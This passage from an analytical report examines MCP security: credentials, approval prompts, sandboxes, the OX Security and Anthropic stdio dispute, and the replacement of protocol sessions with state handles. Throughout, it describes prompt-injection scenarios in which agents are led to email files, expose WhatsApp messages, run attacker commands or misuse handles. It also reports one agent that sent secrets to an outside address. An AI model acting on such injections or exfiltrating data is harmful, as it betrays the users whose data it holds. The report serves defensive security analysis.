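| Credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% |
| Total that mention credentials | about 88% |

A static credential works until someone replaces or revokes it. The main finding would hold even if every server in the large unknown group used OAuth, because the OAuth share would then be about 35%, still well below 53%. Skverer also found that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. This partly follows MCP's recommendation for local servers, so it isn't always careless.

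The survey is a better measure of how long credentials last than of what they permit. A static GitHub token may cover one repository, while an OAuth token may cover a whole account. Skverer wanted to count the tools that could write as well as read, but the model couldn't classify them from the README files. The survey also gives a little-used hobby project the same weight as a popular server, and it is now a year old. It is good evidence that developers often chose static credentials in 2025, but not of what a typical agent is permitted to do today.

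Some developers had little choice but to ask users for long-lived API keys. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that many outside services don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab ask for such keys. The keys often come from a configuration file that the host manages, and if the host stores the file insecurely, another program or user may be able to read them.

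The NSA guidance, published in May 2026, reports similar weaknesses without measuring how common they are. It notes that many implementations have no authentication, and that the rest often don't distinguish between reading, changing and deleting data. It also criticises MCP for leaving token renewal, revocation and expiry largely to developers. The guidance predates the July 2026 version of MCP, but authorisation is still optional in that version.

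The agency mainly advises grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. A weather tool can work with public data, while tools for health or financial records need separate, explicit controls. For private data, the agency prefers a server that the organisation runs locally. It also recommends an outgoing proxy that permits connections only to listed addresses, logs that show who made each call and with which arguments, and regular scans of the company's network for MCP servers that don't require sign-in. None of this requires a new version of MCP. The proxy would also help against injections, because the agent can't send data to a blocked address, but the agent can still misuse an address the company needs, such as GitHub's.

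### Approval prompts

When a permission has to be broad, the host can prompt the user for approval before each call. If the agent proposes to email the payroll file, Maria sees the recipient and can refuse. She knows what she asked the agent to do, and the file server doesn't have that information, so her approval could catch a call that passes the server's three checks but doesn't match her request.

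User approval works only if the user reads the approval request and recognises the danger. Suppose her agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 4,000 results from an injection. She would see a harmful request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If she read one request in ten carefully, she would have about a 10% chance of carefully reading the harmful one. Even then, a request to open her own payroll file might look normal.

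Research on phone permissions supports this worry. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Of those who took the online survey, 3% correctly answered every question about what the permissions meant. These figures show that displaying a permission doesn't ensure an informed decision. They don't give a rate for agents, because the phones are obsolete and a list shown before installation differs from a prompt about a particular email. Invariant Labs noted that many Claude Desktop users avoid the decision by choosing "Always Allow".

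User approval is most useful when requests are rare and show the consequence of the action. "Pay €4,200 to an account you have never used" gives the user something to check, unlike a request to run a tool called `update_record`. A host could therefore allow low-risk reads automatically and require approval for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. But someone must classify the actions correctly, and a read is no longer low-risk if the agent can also send the result to a stranger.

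### Approvals that carry over to later sessions

Hosts save approvals to reduce interruptions. As of early 2026, VS Code let users approve a tool for one call, the current session, the current workspace or all future calls. In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasted until the session ended, but a user's choice not to be asked again about a shell command was saved for the project folder. Claude Code kept lasting permissions in settings files, which later sessions loaded. Either host may have changed these details since then, but the difference between session and saved approvals matters in any host.

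Suppose Maria chooses "always allow" for the email tool while sending Tom a meeting time. The following week, an injection in an invoice makes her agent try to email a file to the supplier. The host has her saved approval, so it sends the message without asking. It has followed her setting, since she did authorise the tool for later sessions. But when she gave that approval, she was thinking of a harmless message in a conversation that contained no text from outsiders.

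A host can reduce this risk by saving limits on an approval along with the tool's name. If Maria approves `send_email` without limits, every later session can use it to email anyone, even though the first session used it only once. She could instead approve email only to Tom, or only to people at her company, and the host could ask again about any other recipient. The approval could also expire when the session ends.

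The tool may also change after she approves it. The NSA guidance warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without another prompt. It cites an Invariant Labs demonstration in which a malicious server was installed alongside an MCP server for WhatsApp. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one that made the agent expose WhatsApp messages. An approval tied only to the server's name would have remained valid after the switch.

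### The dispute over commands that start local servers

Approval was also central to an April 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the security company OX Security over local servers, which communicate through standard input and output (`stdio`). The security company Cantina describes `stdio` in the official software as a way to launch a local process. To start a local server, a host reads a command and its arguments from a configuration and runs them on the user's machine, so anyone who can change the command can run a program with the host's privileges.

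OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports a design flaw in Anthropic's MCP software that thousands of projects inherit. The company began with GPT Researcher, an application that lets users enter the command for a custom MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the application ran any command, even if no MCP server started. If the application was on a shared website, a visitor could therefore take control of the machine running it.

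OX Security ran commands on six live commercial platforms and lists ten affected products, three of which had been patched at the time. It also placed a harmless test version of a malicious server in nine of 11 MCP registries. These findings are substantial, but OX's larger figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, need more care. Downloads don't measure installations, and the 200,000 is an estimate of how many systems might be affected, not a count of those OX broke into. OX also sells tools that detect this problem.

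Anthropic answered that this was expected behaviour. ITPro quotes a statement in which the company said it was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post by the developer of a competing security tool, quotes another reply in which Anthropic called the design a "secure default". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with `stdio` adapters and left developers responsible for checking what they pass to the adapters.

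Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives a more detailed version of this position. A malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it. A library that launches programs can't protect the user from the program it was asked to launch. The policy still counts flaws as vulnerabilities if someone can exploit them remotely or if they let a program escape from a sandbox.

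The two sides are partly describing different users. In a coding editor on Maria's laptop, she approves the command, and Anthropic's answer makes sense if she sees and understands it. On a public website, the person who enters the command may be a stranger, while the owner of the machine has approved nothing. In that case, the website's developer has made a serious mistake by giving strangers access to a program launcher. OX's evidence shows that many developers made this mistake with the same library, which is a good reason to make the library harder to misuse.

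Anthropic's answer also fails if the user is never asked for approval. OX found that an injection could make the coding editor Windsurf run an attacker's command without any action by the user. It also names Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says Windsurf was the only such editor in which the attack needed no user interaction. For the others, protection depends on whether the user understands what they are approving.

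OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- The library would run only servers described in a manifest, not arbitrary commands.
- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before using commands with changing arguments.
- Marketplaces would require signed manifests from developers with verified identities.

The second proposal looks weak given OX's own evidence. The application Flowise already restricted which commands users could run, but OX bypassed this in one step by using an option of a permitted program. A dangerous mode is more promising because a developer would have to choose the risk knowingly and a reviewer could search the code for that choice, though it wouldn't make an unsafe command safe. Signed manifests would help identify who published a server, but a verified developer could still publish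 a malicious one. Anthropic declined to change the design.

### Sandboxes for local servers

Narrow OAuth tokens don't restrict what a local server can do on the machine it runs on. The server normally runs with the user's privileges, so a weather server on Maria's laptop may be able to read her contracts. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files, network addresses and other programs a process can reach. These limits still hold if the model obeys an injection, and to some extent if the server itself is malicious.

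The Model Context Protocol guidance requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the full command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges. For ordinary users, the sandbox seems more important to require. They can't judge from a command whether a program will read their files, while a sandbox can block access to those files even if they don't understand the command. Requiring sandboxes would be harder, because operating systems provide different tools and some servers legitimately need broad access. The NSA guidance suggests AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor, SELinux or seccomp on Linux, with a separate restricted environment for each tool.

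In the attack that combined Anthropic's Git server with the Filesystem server, a sandbox that limited the Git server to the project folder and blocked network access would have kept the attacker's program from reading Maria's login keys or sending the project's code to the attacker. The program might still have run, and it could have damaged the project.

A sandbox also has to cover the right process. In the Sentry attack, the agent ran the harmful command with its own command-line tool, so restricting the Sentry server would not have stopped it. The sandbox must also allow whatever access the tool needs. Even if it blocks a mail server from every file on the laptop and every address except the mail provider's, an injection can still use the server to forward Maria's private messages.

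## Whether MCP is safer without protocol sessions

Maria's conversations about invoices and hiring may use the same access token, in which case a server can't use the token to tell them apart. Version 2026-07-28 of MCP removed another identifier that might have helped, the `Mcp-Session-Id` that a server could give to a client. The maintainers argue that protocol sessions never had a consistent meaning. Some security companies reply that the replacement is easier to leak and leaves each developer to build the necessary checks.

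### What replaced the protocol session

Two Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), the project's formal documents for changing MCP, removed protocol sessions. SEP-2575 removed the `initialize` handshake, in which a client and server first agreed on a protocol version and optional features. Each request now carries this information. The project gives operational reasons for the change. If one machine holds a client's session, the operator can't send that client's requests to whichever machine is free, and the session is lost if that machine crashes. Servers must now authenticate and authorise each request separately.

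SEP-2567 removed the sessions themselves. Under the older version, a shop's server could keep one basket per protocol session. The agent called `add_item`, and the server put the item in that session's basket. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, replaces the hidden link with a state handle:

```
create_basket()                                   returns basket_id "bsk_a1b2c3"
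add_item(basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3", sku: "shoes")   adds the shoes
checkout(basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3")                 places the order
```

The server creates the identifier, and the model reads it in the tool result and copies it into later calls. MCP has no special message or data type for handles, so `basket_id` is ordinary text to the protocol, like the product code beside it. Many servers already used identifiers this way for lasting objects. GitHub's server, for example, returns a number when an agent opens a pull request and accepts that number in later calls.

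### Why the maintainers removed sessions

MCP never defined when a protocol session should begin or end, so each host decided for itself. Alexander describes three common choices, which had very different consequences for a basket:

| Host | When it opened a session | What happened to a basket stored there |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, and until recently Claude.ai | For each tool call | It disappeared before the next call |
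| Most desktop applications and code editors | When the application started | All conversations shared it until a restart |
| Web applications, typically | When the page loaded | It disappeared when the user reloaded the page |

Almost no host resumed an old session after a restart or a lost connection, so a developer who stored a basket in the session couldn't know how long it would last or who would share it.

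The desktop case is also an isolation problem, because Maria's invoice conversation could access salary figures that a server had stored for her hiring conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same hazard, where instructions from one conversation influence another through a shared server.

Everything stored in a session also had to be shared or isolated together. Suppose an agent starts several subagents to research products on different websites. They should all add to one basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they have separate baskets. With handles, the main agent creates one basket and gives its ID to all the subagents, and each subagent creates its own browser.

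This flexibility creates a security risk because, in Alexander's design, the model decides what to share and what to keep apart, and it may have read an attacker's text. A handle is one more argument that an attacker can try to change through injection. In MCPTox, attacks that altered an argument of a legitimate call succeeded more often than other kinds of attack.

To estimate how much the change would break, Alexander's proposal includes an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, which a language model classified:

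| Use of the session ID | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| None in the application's own code | 90.0% |
| Standard code for matching messages to connections | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
| Storing application state, such as a basket | 2.5% |
| Sending a client to the same machine each time | 0.7% |
| Storing login data | 0.5% |

Only the last three groups, 3.7% of the sample, used the ID for their own purposes. This supports the claim that few servers would break, although the survey gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a popular service.

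The proposal lists no migration work for the 90%, which is too optimistic. Local servers never had an `Mcp-Session-Id`, so a local server that keeps one browser open for as long as it runs would fall into that group. Alexander calls such servers the most common kind of stateful server and recommends switching them to handles too, because one running process may serve several conversations.

### What the critics object to

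Under the older version, the session ID travelled in an HTTP header that the model never saw. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, written for the security company Backslash, objects that a handle is part of the conversation, so it is included when people copy the conversation into support tickets, chat messages and shared transcripts. Alexander accepts that handles will appear in more places, but sees this as wider exposure of an old weakness, since a stolen session ID could also give an attacker access.

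Pik's comparison makes the old design look safer than it was. She describes session IDs as tied to an address, a connection or a user, and claims that anyone who has a handle can gain access. Alexander notes that in practice the Python SDK accepted a session ID without checking who sent it, and a handle gives a stranger access only if a server also fails to check. The post's remedy is software that Backslash sells to monitor the computers where agents run, but Pik's point about exposure is still correct.

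Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri write in their Akamai analysis, *The New MCP Specification*, that the new version eliminates protocol session hijacking, but they worry about what developers will build to replace those sessions. If a server numbers its workflows 1001, 1002 and 1003 and accepts any number it receives, an attacker can guess a number and take over someone else's workflow. Zavodchik told SecurityWeek, in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, that important boundaries are now "entirely dependent on how developers implement them".

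Tampering with `requestState` is a related risk. A server can give this object to the client when it needs more information to finish a call. The client returns the object with the answer, and any of the server's machines can then continue the work. A payment server might store the amount and the recipient in the object. If the server doesn't check the returned copy, anyone who can alter the object can change the payment. A cryptographic signature would reveal the change. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification includes a warning to verify the object but doesn't prescribe a method.

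Pik and Zavodchik and colleagues wrote before the July release, and their handle attacks are scenarios rather than reported incidents. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, written after the release, adds that a prompt injection in a support ticket or a tool result could give an attacker a valid handle. The title's claim is true only for servers that treat the handle as a credential. Kale and the maintainers both recommend checking the handle on every request.

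Sources disagree about how many developers will protect the handles that replace session IDs. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, from the identity company Descope, makes the most persuasive case for concern. The session ID belonged to the protocol, so developers found warnings about it in the specification. A handle such as a basket ID looks like ordinary business data, so a developer may never think to protect it. SDK maintainers could also fix session checks once for every server that used their library, as the Python maintainers did, but a library can't identify which of a server's text arguments are handles.

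Automated tests may not catch the omission either. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, the documentation of an independent SDK, points out that the MCP project has no conformance tests for handles. The problem is familiar from websites, though, where every shop has to check that a customer who requests an order owns it. Many do, but forgetting the check is one of the most common errors in web programming.

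### Binding a handle to its user

The maintainers' security guidance on stolen state handles prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends storing each item under a key that combines the user ID from the verified token with the handle (`<user_id>:<handle>`), as it did for session IDs.

Suppose a personnel server creates a salary worksheet in Maria's hiring conversation and returns the handle `sheet_k7Qd`. Different senders would get these results:

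| Who sends the handle | Key the server looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's hiring conversation | `maria:sheet_k7Qd` | Accepted |
| Tom, who copied the handle from a shared transcript | `tom:sheet_k7Qd` | Refused |
| Maria's invoice conversation | `maria:sheet_k7Qd` | Accepted |

The rule works against Tom, and it also stops a reverse attack, in which an outsider creates a worksheet in their own account and uses an injection to make Maria's agent write salaries into it. The server would look for the outsider's handle under Maria's name and find nothing. This protection depends on tokens that identify individual users. If a hosted application uses one account for everyone, Maria and Tom have the same user ID and the server can't distinguish them.

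A server without authentication can't apply the rule at all, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits for such handles, and a limited lifetime. If $m$ handles of $b$ random bits are in use and an attacker makes $g$ guesses, the chance of finding one is at most about

$$\frac{g\,m}{2^{b}}.$$

If a million handles are in use and an attacker makes a billion guesses per second for a year, the chance of guessing a valid handle is about one in ten quadrillion. The random bits don't help if the attacker reads the handle in a transcript, but expiry limits how long a stolen handle works.

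Binding a handle to one user also conflicts with Alexander's claim that Maria could share her work with a colleague by passing on the ID. Under the recommended key, the server would refuse the colleague. To allow sharing, it would have to keep a list of permitted users for each item. Alexander's model for this is Google Docs, where knowing a document's address doesn't give someone permission to open it.

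The last row of the table shows the limit of the official reply. The invoice conversation can use the salary worksheet because both conversations belong to Maria. The server has followed the guidance exactly, but if Maria didn't authorise the sharing, isolation between her sessions has still failed.

The invoice conversation would first need the handle, which it could find in a shared notes file or in the agent's long-term memory. The server might also supply it. Alexander suggests that servers offer an optional tool for listing existing items, so a model can recover a lost handle. If the tool lists everything Maria owns, any of her conversations can obtain all her handles. MCP's extension for long-running tasks no longer has a command to list them, and *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, a third-party summary, explains that listing all tasks isn't safe without sessions. Filtering the list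 by user would protect Maria's items from Tom, but not from her other conversations.

Maria has probably lost little protection here. A server that stored the worksheet by protocol session would have denied the invoice conversation access to it only if the host had opened a separate session for each conversation, and Alexander found that few hosts did. But hosts could have separated conversations this way, and the new version removes that option.

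### What would separate one user's conversations

The authorisation server could issue a separate token for each conversation. This isn't enough if the server only reads the user ID, because both tokens identify Maria. The token would also have to contain a conversation ID, and the server would have to include it in the key:

`<user_id>:<conversation_id>:<handle>`

The invoice conversation would then look for the worksheet under the wrong conversation ID and fail. That ID has to come from the signed token, since a prompt-injected model could change an ordinary tool argument. A post on negiadventures, a software developer's blog, proposes a similar design, in which every tool call carries a session claim and the server works out the customer and workspace itself. The design is meant to prevent failures such as a messaging tool reusing an approval from a different conversation. The post is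 only a proposal, so it isn't evidence that anyone runs such a system.

This design would make legitimate reuse harder. If Maria continued her hiring work in a new conversation the next day, the server would refuse the old handle until she authorised the transfer. Alexander sees easy reuse as an advantage of handles, because a saved conversation keeps its handles and can resume on another device. The stricter key would still allow a saved conversation to resume if the host gave it the same ID when it was reopened.

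The host could also do the filtering, without any change to the server. It tracks which conversation each call comes from, so it could record the handles that each conversation receives and block calls that use any other handle. It would have to record only handles that came from the server's creation tool or from Maria. If it recorded every string in the context, a supplier could get a handle approved by writing it in an invoice.

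The host can't recognise a handle, because nothing in the protocol marks `sheet_k7Qd` as the name of stored state. It would need separate rules for each server. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could mark handles in a tool's schema, so hosts can keep them when they shorten a long conversation, pass them to another agent or clean up afterwards. The same marks would let a host check which conversation a handle belongs to.

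Some systems already restrict an agent's tools from outside the model. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's agentic workflows, which run GitHub's MCP server in read-only mode and send changes through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway decides which tools the agent can see. These controls limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection, but a list of permitted tools doesn't determine which handles the agent may pass to them. The official guidance doesn't include a check on handles either, so a company that wants to isolate one user's conversations from each other can't assume that a compliant server performs one.

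### Tool lists without sessions

Removing sessions also affects how a server can limit the tools available to an agent. Under the new rules, a server may vary its tool list based on the authorisation in the request, but not on the connection or earlier calls. If Maria's token permits only reading, the file server can leave `write_file` out of the list. If two of her conversations use the same token, they should get the same list, even if only one needs to change files.

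To give the invoice conversation fewer tools, the host must therefore use a narrower token for it or remove tools from the list before the model sees them. The server must still check every call, since leaving a tool off the list doesn't stop someone from calling it by name.

Previously, a database server could list only `connect_database` at first and add `query` after the agent had connected. Alexander's proposal rules this out. The server now lists both tools from the start, and `query` requires a `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns. An injection may lead the model to call `query` before connecting, but the call fails without a valid ID. A developer who hid `query` as a safeguard needs to have the server check the ID instead.

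The maintainers wanted stable lists mainly for speed. If lists can differ between sessions, 20 subagents that each use the same five servers must fetch 100 lists. If each server's list is the same in every session, the host can fetch five and share them among the subagents.

Stable tool lists have a modest security benefit too. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, a malicious server changed its tool description after its second use. MCP's rules now forbid servers from changing their lists because of earlier calls, but a malicious server can ignore this. A host also can't treat every change as an attack, because an honest server's list may change when its developer releases a new version. But if a server returns different lists for the same token on two connections at about the same time, the host has reason to investigate.

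### Public and private caches

Servers now have to label their lists, and the contents of any resources a client reads, with rules for caching, which means storing an answer for reuse. Resources are data, such as files, that a server offers separately from its tools. Each label gives the time in milliseconds that the client may consider the copy fresh, and a scope, `public` or `private`, that determines who may receive it. The rules don't cover the results of tool calls, so they don't let a client reuse one user's basket contents or invoice search for another.

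Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a gateway to give a public cached response to any user, even if the first user had to sign in to get it. A private response may be reused only within the same authorisation context, and a different access token requires a different cache. This keeps one user's private responses from being reused for another user, but two of the same user's conversations can share a private response if they use the same token. Giving each conversation its own token would also separate the caches.

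The original proposal, *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), prohibited shared caches only from giving private results to a different user, so one user's tokens could have shared a cached copy. The final rule is stricter. If Maria has a broad token and a narrow one, it also keeps the broad token's tool list from appearing in a conversation that uses the narrow one.

A wrong cache scope label can leak data without any attacker. If a server marks Maria's personal tool list as public, Tom may see tools he isn't allowed to use, although the server should refuse his calls. If it marks her salary file as public, a gateway can send it to him without contacting the server again. The specification therefore forbids servers from relying on the cache scope alone for access control.

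By default, the MCP Python SDK labels every result as private and immediately out of date, and MCP PHP SDK's *Caching* describes the same default. An accidental leak would usually require a developer to turn on public caching for the wrong data.

McCaffrey considers the security risk of an overly long cache time minimal because clients can ignore it, which seems right for a tool list that is outdated but harmless. But if an attacker briefly controls a server and inserts a poisoned tool description with a cache time of 24 hours, clients may keep using it for a day after the owner repairs the server. A gateway with a public copy could also pass the description to users who connect after the repair. Owners can notify clients that a list has changed, but only clients that subscribed will receive the notification.

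### The deprecation of Roots

The Roots feature lets a client tell a server which folders are relevant to the current work. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) calls the feature "informational guidance" and explains that the protocol doesn't make servers stay within the listed folders. Version 2026-07-28 deprecates Roots but keeps it for at least 12 months. Pik is therefore wrong to describe Roots as a mechanism that restricted which files an agent could access, and to claim that its removal leaves agents without enforced boundaries.

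Pik also describes an agent that was supposed to write a usage report but read 340 other files, some containing passwords and keys, and sent secrets to an outside address. Nobody had limited its access to files. The leak happened under an earlier version of MCP, so it shows the danger of running an agent without limits rather than one created by the new version.

Van Gent (2026) argues in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that Roots should be deprecated because few clients and servers used it and its meaning was vague. He expects a small security benefit, since servers will no longer learn about a user's folders through Roots. But some protection may be lost, because the specification asked servers to respect the listed folders and well-behaved servers may have done so.

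The suggested replacements also differ in how well they resist injection. One is to pass the folder as a tool argument, but the model writes the arguments, so an injection could make it name another folder. Having an administrator set the folder in the server's configuration is safer, and a sandbox is safer still because it restricts the server even if the server has a bug.

### Clients and servers on older versions

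Protocol sessions remained in use after 28 July. Servers may support both versions, and many clients can fall back to the older one. Over HTTP, such a client first sends a request in the new format, then performs the old handshake if the server rejects it. MCP Python SDK's *Deprecated features* describes a legacy setting that makes a client use the older behaviour from the start.

Some servers already ran without session IDs. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the older version required the handshake but let each server decide whether to assign a session ID. Every official SDK except the one for PHP already offered a mode without session IDs. For a server that ran in that mode and kept no state between calls, removing sessions changes little about the risk of hijacking.

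A server that supports both versions and keeps state has to bind both old session IDs and new handles to their users. If its old code accepts a session ID without checking the owner, an attacker with a stolen ID can use the older version to avoid the checks on new requests. The operator can remove that risk by switching off the older version, but clients that haven't been updated will then stop working.
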